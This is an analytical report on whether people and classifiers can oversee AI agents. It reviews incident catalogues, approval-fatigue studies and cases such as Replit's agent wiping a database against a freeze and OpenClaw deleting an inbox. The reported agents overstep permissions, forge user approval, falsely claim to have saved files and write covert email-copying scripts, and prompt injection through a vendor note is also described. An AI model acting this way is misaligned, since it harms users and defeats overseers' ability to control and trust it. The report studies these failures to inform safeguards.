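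The case for unattended work is stronger if models rarely attempt serious harm, and Anthropic says they rarely do. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company said it had assessed Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as posing "very low alignment risk". The full rating for Opus 5, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, was very low "but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

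These are Anthropic's assessments of models it trains and sells, and it decides how much risk counts as "very low". It also has better access to the models than any outsider, so its rating is some evidence. But a deployer can't put the rating into the expected-loss formula, because it doesn't include an expected number of harmful attempts per million actions. Anthropic's comparison with earlier models is more informative than the label, because it reports an increase in risk. Mint reports that in the month of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations.

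### Whether a filter can be a security boundary

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he objects to treating it as a security boundary, a barrier that holds whatever an attacker does. A classifier is probabilistic, so it catches only some bad actions, and Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade". He prefers deterministic limits, which give the same result every time and don't depend on a model's judgement. In August he wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and that he meant to work on running agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm.

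Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defence "has a non-zero miss rate", but argues that the fair comparison is with the human reviewers people actually have. Cat Wu of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, said that for prompt injection and data theft the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic also argues that its layers of defence reinforce one another. A separate check scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. To succeed, an attack has to get past that check, take over the agent, and then produce an action accepted by the classifier, which has not seen the attacker's text. If each of two checks independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both.

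It is doubtful that the two checks would fail independently when the same attacker designs a message to defeat both. The perfect score against 720 injection attempts is also compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.4%, or about 4% if the ten repetitions of each scenario count as a single test. Either rate would fail Willison's standard. Rehberger's later attack on Opus 5 suggests that Willison was right to wait for independent tests.

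Willison's standard is right for attackers but too strict for accidents. A coding agent that misreads an instruction to "clean up" isn't looking for the classifier's blind spots, so halving the miss rate roughly halves the damage. A misaligned agent falls between the two, because it may choose its actions to avoid detection, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner, but it can't rehearse for weeks on its own copy of the system as an attacker can.

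Some developers are trying to make deterministic limits more selective. Microsoft offers an experimental feature, FIDES, that labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels stay with the content through each tool the agent uses, and the system checks them against fixed rules before a sensitive tool runs. Such a rule could stop the invoice agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another, however cleverly someone worded the request. Payments would be harder to protect, because every bill comes from outside the company and is therefore untrusted. A rule against making payments based on untrusted text would block every genuine bill along with the false account number.

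## Do agents misuse their access in ordinary use?

How much protection a deployer needs depends partly on how often agents overstep when nobody is trying to provoke them. Letting agents work unattended within fairly loose limits carries little risk if they rarely overstep, but the case for withholding access is much stronger if they often do. The blackmail simulations don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Two organisations have collected incidents that nobody set out to provoke, one from developers' documents and its own tests, the other from social media posts. Both found agents that exceeded their instructions and sometimes lied about it, but neither can determine how often this happens.

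### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, began the list for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds cases as it finds them. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases.

METR scores each incident on two scales. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its assigned scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using an exploit to get onto the internet. The deception scale covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine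 security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so an incident's tier is probably more reliable than its exact rank.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

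This is good news for people who rely on monitoring, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that successfully wiped its logs would be much less likely to appear there, so the absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

At least two-fifths of the incidents in METR's collection come from tests rather than ordinary work. METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. It chose the ones it found most interesting in a quick review, out of more than 100 solutions in which it judged that the model had cheated. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. The collection is useful here because METR left out tests designed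 to elicit misbehaviour.

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic incidents involve Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, and a developer that published nothing would have a count of zero, so these counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave.

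The catalogue is better evidence of motive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Most of the invoice agent's work is easy, so it would seldom have that motive. But some bills match no order, and an agent told to clear the inbox by Friday might invent a match.

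### Incidents that users post on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for incidents in public posts. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), it searched X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deceit or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence that an AI system had misbehaved in real use. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least five.

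Two human experts also scored 52 posts. Agreement was 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, and 0.70 between the two experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic scoring therefore seems about as reliable as a person's. But it can't establish whether a post is true, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some screenshots may be fake or leave out important context.

About three-quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly five. At that score, misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation than ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the source. Only 30 incidents scored seven or more. The study's term "scheming-related" also covers misbehaviour that the agent did not try to hide.

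Many of the posts describe agents using permissions in ways their users had not expected. While setting up a demonstration account, one agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. A Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself the right to change other files. After losing access to the chat service Discord, another agent took over a second agent's account and kept posting. An agent with access to a user's email kept deleting messages after she told it to stop.

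The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider adoption as one possible cause. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came out in those months, as did more capable coding models from several developers.

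The think tank has since turned the project into a permanent Loss of Control Observatory, with money from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
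| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The near-doubling in July attracted attention, including an entry in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But the daily figures show that it mostly reversed a fall since March, when the observatory recorded a peak of 10.5 incidents a day. The latest 30-day figure is only about 8% above that peak. If the search method stayed the same, the count halved and then recovered within about four months, which seems too fast to reflect a change in how models behave.

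News coverage of a July break-in by OpenAI's agents may have contributed to this by making readers more willing to post about their own agents. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts.

### Four cases in more detail

Most posts don't explain what the agent had permission to do or who was supervising it. These four cases are better documented:

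| Agent | Permission | Supervision | Action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Change a live database | The user was in the chat and had ordered a freeze, but nothing enforced it | Wiped the database | Lost records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, later restored |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's broad rights over a live system | An engineer, with no second person required to approve | Deleted an environment in order to rebuild it | A 13-hour outage |
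| Claude Code, early 2026 | Manage all of a teaching platform's cloud systems | The owner was watching and let the command run | Deleted the whole platform | Lost 2.5 years of student work, later restored |
| A personal assistant, August 2026 | A customer's gym account, and whatever the booking system failed to block | No approval of the specific changes | Booked too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list | A stranger lost their place, which the agent couldn't restore |

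Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it as he went. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that emptied the database and then wrote that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin was able to restore it. He had also caught the agent filling the database with invented people. When he asked why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had panicked. That answer is poor evidence of the cause, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

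Lemkin's freeze was only a request to the model. Replit responded by separating development databases from the ones customers use. With that separation, the same command would have emptied a test copy instead. Requiring approval for destructive commands would very likely have worked too, because Lemkin had already made clear that he would refuse.

The Amazon case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe it as a 13-hour outage of AWS infrastructure in which the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region, and blamed user error. The company said that Kiro normally asks for authorisation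 before it acts, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

Amazon and its critics disagree more about who was at fault than about what happened. The agent chose a drastic fix, and the engineer's permissions allowed it. By Amazon's account, a narrower role would have prevented the outage, which is a good argument for least privilege. The company also says it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is an approval gate.

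An approval gate might not have helped in the third case. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, asked Claude Code to clean up duplicate cloud resources. The agent was working from an old file that also listed the live platform, and it proposed a command that deletes everything in the file. Grigorev wrote that the proposal had looked logical, so he didn't stop it. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups, and he got his data back about a day later only because Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy. If the software had shown him a list of what it was about to delete, including the live database, he would surely have refused. Deletion protection, or a backup in an account that the agent couldn't reach, would have saved the data even if he had approved. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reportedly deleted a production database in July 2026.

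The gym case is the smallest of the four. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued an alert the day after ABC News reported the case. According to ASD (2026), the assistant changed the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant did what the user had asked for, but in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved.

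Narrower access on the user's side would have done little here, because the assistant needed the account to book a class, and the account should never have allowed it to affect another customer's place. The gym could have prevented the harm by having its server check each request. ASD advises businesses with online services to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate their users properly. It also advises people to approve what their agents do, especially where other users may be affected. Approval would have helped if the user was considerate, but the user stood to gain a place in the class, and the customer who was harmed had no say.

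None of these agents paid bills, but one in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection managed the reserves of a cryptocurrency. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency, and it sent tokens worth about $270,000. The price of the cryptocurrency it managed then fell by 60%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the transfer to the stranger's manipulation and the agent's poor resistance to it. A cap on each payment would have limited the loss.

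### Mistake, overreach or deception?

Grigorev's case looks like a mistake. Claude Code relied on an outdated file, and nothing suggests that it realised it was about to delete the live platform. The Kiro incident may well have been a mistake too. A person who deletes a system to fix it has usually misjudged the consequences, and Amazon has published nothing to suggest that Kiro knew it was exceeding its instructions.

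The gym assistant comes closer to overreach. It got around a limit on bookings and took away someone else's place to get what its user wanted. ASD calls this specification gaming, which is when an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Whether it was overreach in METR's sense depends on whether the assistant knew the gym didn't allow it. ASD doesn't mention the assistant trying to conceal what it did.

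Replit's agent is the hardest to classify. It disobeyed an explicit order, which suggests overreach, but models also lose track of instructions during long tasks, as OpenAI found with its own models. Its claim that the data was gone for good could have been a lie or a wrong guess. The records of invented people look more like deception, because they gave the false impression that the app worked. Still, filling an empty table with sample data is quite normal in software development, and the fault may have been not telling Lemkin that the data was fake.

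Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly found across their whole collection that the more severe the harm, the harder it was to show that the agent had schemed. Database deletions and outages could also come from a misread instruction or a failure to foresee the consequences. They found better evidence of deception in less damaging cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. In another, an agent that had failed to start a different model pretended to be that model for seven hours.

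The most worrying reports for deployers who rely on approval are of agents that forged it. In one case from the original study, Claude wrote itself a message saying "Please deploy", published a website, deleted files, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. IT之家 lists similar cases from the observatory's August report. One agent imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete a folder of source code. Another, which needed human approval for certain tasks, made up the approval and carried on.

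A model may write the user's reply simply because it is continuing the text of a conversation in which the user usually says "yes, go ahead". Whether or not that is the reason, the remedy is the same. Consent has to arrive by a route that the agent can't write to, such as a button in a separate program, and the software that holds the credential has to check for it. Otherwise, the invoice agent could release a payment without the clerk's approval by writing "approved by the clerk" itself.

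### Whether anything resembles the blackmail

All four agents were trying to finish a task, and none was protecting itself. As far as anyone has reported, none had learned that it would be replaced or had threatened anybody. More broadly, METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no explicit case of an agent guarding its goals against change, but they suspect that coding agents that keep deploying code after being told not to may be doing something similar.

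The incident closest to blackmail is the only one they scored eight out of nine. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this.

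Like Alex in the simulation, this agent used a person's reputation to pressure him, and it could do so without asking anyone. But it was trying to get its code accepted rather than to ensure its own survival, it had no secret to exploit, and it attacked at once instead of making a threat. Narrower access would easily have prevented the attack, since an agent doesn't need a blog to submit code. Requiring its owner to approve anything it published under a real person's name would also have prevented it, provided the owner read the post.

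A later incident more closely resembles the espionage scenario. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context, the text it works from, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might have come from training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but it isn't sure. Nobody has reported a threat or a conflict of goals that could explain the behaviour, so it is harder to interpret than Alex's. The incident does show that a model can produce a plan to leak email without an invented scenario.

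The lack of real blackmail is only limited reassurance, because Alex's position is unusual. It combines a threat of replacement, damaging information and the freedom to send messages. Agents may have taken billions of actions and met all three conditions no more than a handful of times. The record therefore supports Anthropic's statement in 2025 that such situations would be uncommon, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do in one. These situations should become less rare as more agents read whole mailboxes.

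### Why these counts give no rate

The expected-loss formula requires a rate of harmful attempts, which is the number of harmful attempts agents made divided by the total number of actions they took. The public collections contain a small, biased sample of harmful attempts and no data on total actions.

The observatory counts an incident only if the user notices it, recognises that it matters, and posts about it on X with a screenshot. The search then has to find the post, and the model has to give it at least five points. Professional developers often can't share transcripts, because their employers' work is confidential. Even so, most of the cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye. People in other jobs, such as accountants whose agents misfile invoices, may never post about it. Eastern Eye also reports that the observatory thinks its figures are probably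 too low.

The table shows how the incident rate would vary with the share of all real incidents that July's 306 represent and with the number of actions agents took that month. Both of these are guesses, and all the figures except the 306 are invented.

| Share of real incidents that the observatory counts | If agents took 100 million actions | If agents took 10 billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
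| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33,000 |

The highest rate in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. At the highest rate, the invoice agent, which takes 104,000 actions a year, would overstep about 315 times a year. At the lowest, it would do so about once in 32 years. The observatory's count is consistent with both rates, so people could use it to argue either for withholding access or for letting agents run unattended. An average over all agents also might not apply to the invoice agent, because a coding agent that runs commands all day has many more chances to destroy something than an agent that mostly reads bills.

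Other collections have the same problem. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases largely from the news, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. The observatory found twice as many in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already noticed that the database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, since journalists seldom report incidents such as a deleted folder. The two projects also define an incident differently, so neither count can be used to correct the other.

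AI developers are better placed to estimate a rate because they hold logs of what their models did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If even a small share of those were serious, the public collections have missed most of the problem. But this count also lacks a denominator, and many of the episodes may come from testing and training. Many of the breaches by developers' own agents in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) happened during tests. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval did include a denominator, but it covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged.

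Trends in reported incidents are a little easier to interpret than levels. If people report a constant share of incidents, a fivefold rise in reports means a fivefold rise in incidents. But if agents also took five times as many actions, the rate per action would be unchanged. A deployer whose own use isn't growing would then face no more risk than before, though society as a whole would have five times as many incidents.

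The severity of past incidents is also a poor guide to the severity of future ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophes and describe most of the harm as minor or easy to repair. They attribute this to the work agents have been doing, mostly with code and data, where backups can undo a good deal of damage. They expect the same tendencies to do much more harm as agents gain access to financial systems and critical infrastructure.

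A company can measure its own agent because it knows how many actions the agent takes and can have someone check a random sample, including actions that nobody complained about. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 1,000 actions, the true rate of bad actions is probably below about 3 in 1,000, which for the invoice agent still allows up to about 312 a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need a clean sample of about 30,000 actions, which would take 250 hours to review at 30 seconds each. These estimates hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad action.

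## Do people catch an agent's harmful actions?

Approval gates and audits both depend on a person recognising a bad action when they see it. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, questioned that assumption before today's agents existed. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. The policies were written as if people could do this job, but Green concluded from the evidence that they can't. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are also often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

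Someone who approves an agent's actions has much the same job, and it can go wrong in four ways. The agent may send more requests than the person can read. Each approval that causes no problem makes the person more willing to approve the next request. Some actions look harmless one at a time but do harm together. Some agents also act faster than a person can follow.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people programming with an agent, separates how carefully people think they checked the agent's work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they dealt with a defect the experimenters had planted. Checking protects people only if they deal with the defect, but many available figures measure how careful people thought they were or what they visibly did.

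### Rare harm among routine requests

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's March figures. This rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the invoice agent's case, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests.

The same base rate makes the reviewer's job very hard, because only one action in 10,000 is harmful. A clerk who checked all 400 of the invoice agent's daily actions would meet a harmful one about every 25 working days, after about 83 hours of reading. If the clerk wrongly refused 1% of the harmless actions, they would block about 100 of them for every harmful one that came up. Nearly every suspicion would be unfounded, which would teach the clerk to be less suspicious.

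Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts, using the 1,053 paid testers whose results it compared with auto mode's. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

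Having these people review commands alongside the classifier would have made almost no difference. They refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at stake would probably check more carefully. This difference may explain why the testers caught so little even at the start, but it doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

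Developers rate their own vigilance more highly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving each request defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

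### Trust, experience and interruptions

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause rare harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 are all harmless, and the user would then see the same record as with a perfectly safe agent.

People still come to trust agents more as they use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when Claude stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

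Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every action in advance rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action at the prompt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The survey by Salerno and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

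An interruption doesn't mean that the user caught something harmful. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but nobody measured how many. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never liked.

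Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. This is sensible for code, which people can usually test before release and restore afterwards. Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls on its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Claude, which also classified these calls, rated only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible and found some sign of human involvement in 73%. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

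The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to office work because software engineering accounts for nearly half of those calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. The invoice agent sends 100 emails a day, so at least a quarter of its actions are irreversible. For an agent like this, it makes sense to watch the reversible actions and interrupt when needed, and to keep prior approval for the irreversible ones.

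People seem to be least involved in an agent's work on complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

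Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
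| The same facts as the full log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display stated the combined effect in plain words, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When that information was also arranged well, people gave 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 instead of 39, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest displays did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

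Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees only one unsafe request a month would probably approve a larger share of them.

A better display can also make people more confident in an agent's wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although the agent's steps were on the screen. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted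 a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

That is automation bias, and it is stronger when nobody has asked the person to check anything. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job candidates, with help from an agent that the experimenters had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the agent's procedure and didn't look closely at its output. These people had no approval gate, so the study is weak evidence of how well gates work, but it does show that deployers can expect little from general alertness. Li and colleagues also found that warnings work best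 when they interrupt the user and are easy to check.

### An inbox deleted faster than its owner could react

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs is to guard against misbehaving AI. She had let the AI agent OpenClaw manage a test inbox for weeks, and it did well enough to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Instead, it started deleting emails. Tom's Hardware reports that she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and then ran to the computer to kill the processes by hand. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

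Yue thought her real inbox might have been too large. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when the text an agent is working from gets too long, the software compresses it so the agent can continue. In this case, the compression apparently removed her instruction to wait.

Weeks of good work on a small inbox couldn't have revealed a fault that appeared only with a large one. Yue didn't neglect an approval step either, because there wasn't one. Her instruction to wait was only text that the agent read, much like Lemkin's freeze on Replit's agent. If the mail system had held every deletion until she clicked a button, it wouldn't have mattered that the agent forgot her instruction.

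Once the deletions began, even someone watching closely would have reacted too late. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 16 seconds to judge even the most minimal prompt, and an agent deleting one message a second would have removed 16 messages by then.

Slower agents are hard to watch too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising agents that operate a screen had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Some coding agents also split work among several sub-agents at once, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said you can't really perceive what the sub-agents are doing.

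### Authorised tasks and chosen operations

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that much human oversight operates at the wrong level. People authorise a task described in ordinary language, the agent chooses the operations (individual commands and tool calls), and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record might list 47 approved operations without showing what outcome they were leading to. Huang adds that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify the level at which oversight must work, and that Singapore's framework doesn't specify how to detect when a series of permitted operations is drifting towards something nobody authorised.

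In a keyboard sale reported by Mint, Matt Robb chose "Always" when Muse asked for permission, which approved a whole class of operations in advance. Muse then gave a buyer his pickup address. Robb might have been able to cancel the sale, but he couldn't take back the address. The clearer prompt that Meta promised should help people understand what "Always" means, but they would still have to anticipate every possible offer and buyer when they grant it. A narrower permission could have let Muse negotiate but withhold the address until Robb had accepted the buyer.

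Most people are more cautious than Robb when they set rules in advance, but not when the request arrives. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assignment, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. When a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to the person, 54% were blocked. People who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked 40%.

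Few of the standing rules were careless, since people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. But when the assistant did ask, people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The results for standing rules differed by a statistically reliable margin from those for approving every action, but not from those for the model's sorting.

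Not all of these approvals should count as failures. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, even though it wasn't part of the assignment. It is more troubling that about 35% of the people who approved every action let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to see.

Huang's argument is less convincing for the deletion cases it begins with. Deleting a live database is a single operation that is harmful on its own. Lemkin had no gate on it, so his case is weak evidence about whether gates operate at the wrong level.

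As a remedy, Huang points to a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate only tasks whose outcomes software can verify. The invoice company could verify some outcomes this way, for example by checking that every payment matches a bill and goes to a known account. Open-ended tasks are harder to verify. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, so they couldn't have written it down at the start.

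### Whether better gates would work

Defenders of approval can reply that these faults discredit only poorly designed approval steps, since many of the failures involve prompts that came too often or left out what mattered. Some evidence supports this. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a fuller and better-arranged display more than halved unsafe approvals. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people do save their attention for such requests, it makes sense to send them few others.

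Sending fewer prompts improves the numbers. The table shows what a clerk would face in a year with the invoice agent, which makes 10.4 harmful attempts among 104,000 actions. The middle row uses the earlier scheme of 21 gated actions a day and generously assumes that every harmful attempt falls among them. The last row uses the error rates Anthropic measured for its classifier in March.

| What the clerk reviews | Requests per year | Harmful ones among them | Share that are harmful |
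|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 104,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 21 gated actions a day | 5,460 | 10.4 | 1 in 525 |
| Only what a classifier flags | about 425 | 8.6 | 1 in 49 |

A clerk with fewer than two requests a day could easily spend several minutes on each. But a higher share of harmful requests doesn't guarantee careful answers. In Yan's experiment, seven of the ten actions the model referred to people were overreach, and people still approved those seven 46% of the time. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode lead to an interruption. Prompts can therefore become rare, but this figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

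For the clearest dangers, it may therefore be safer to block the action than to ask the user to approve it. Anthropic's auto mode classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

People could also review plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they engage more with plans. But they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were dangerous. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning failed to give them an appropriate level of trust. An agent can also depart from an approved plan unless software enforces it. One person interviewed by Salerno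 and colleagues approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Plan review is a good way to settle what the agent should do, but a payment to a new account still needs a separate check.

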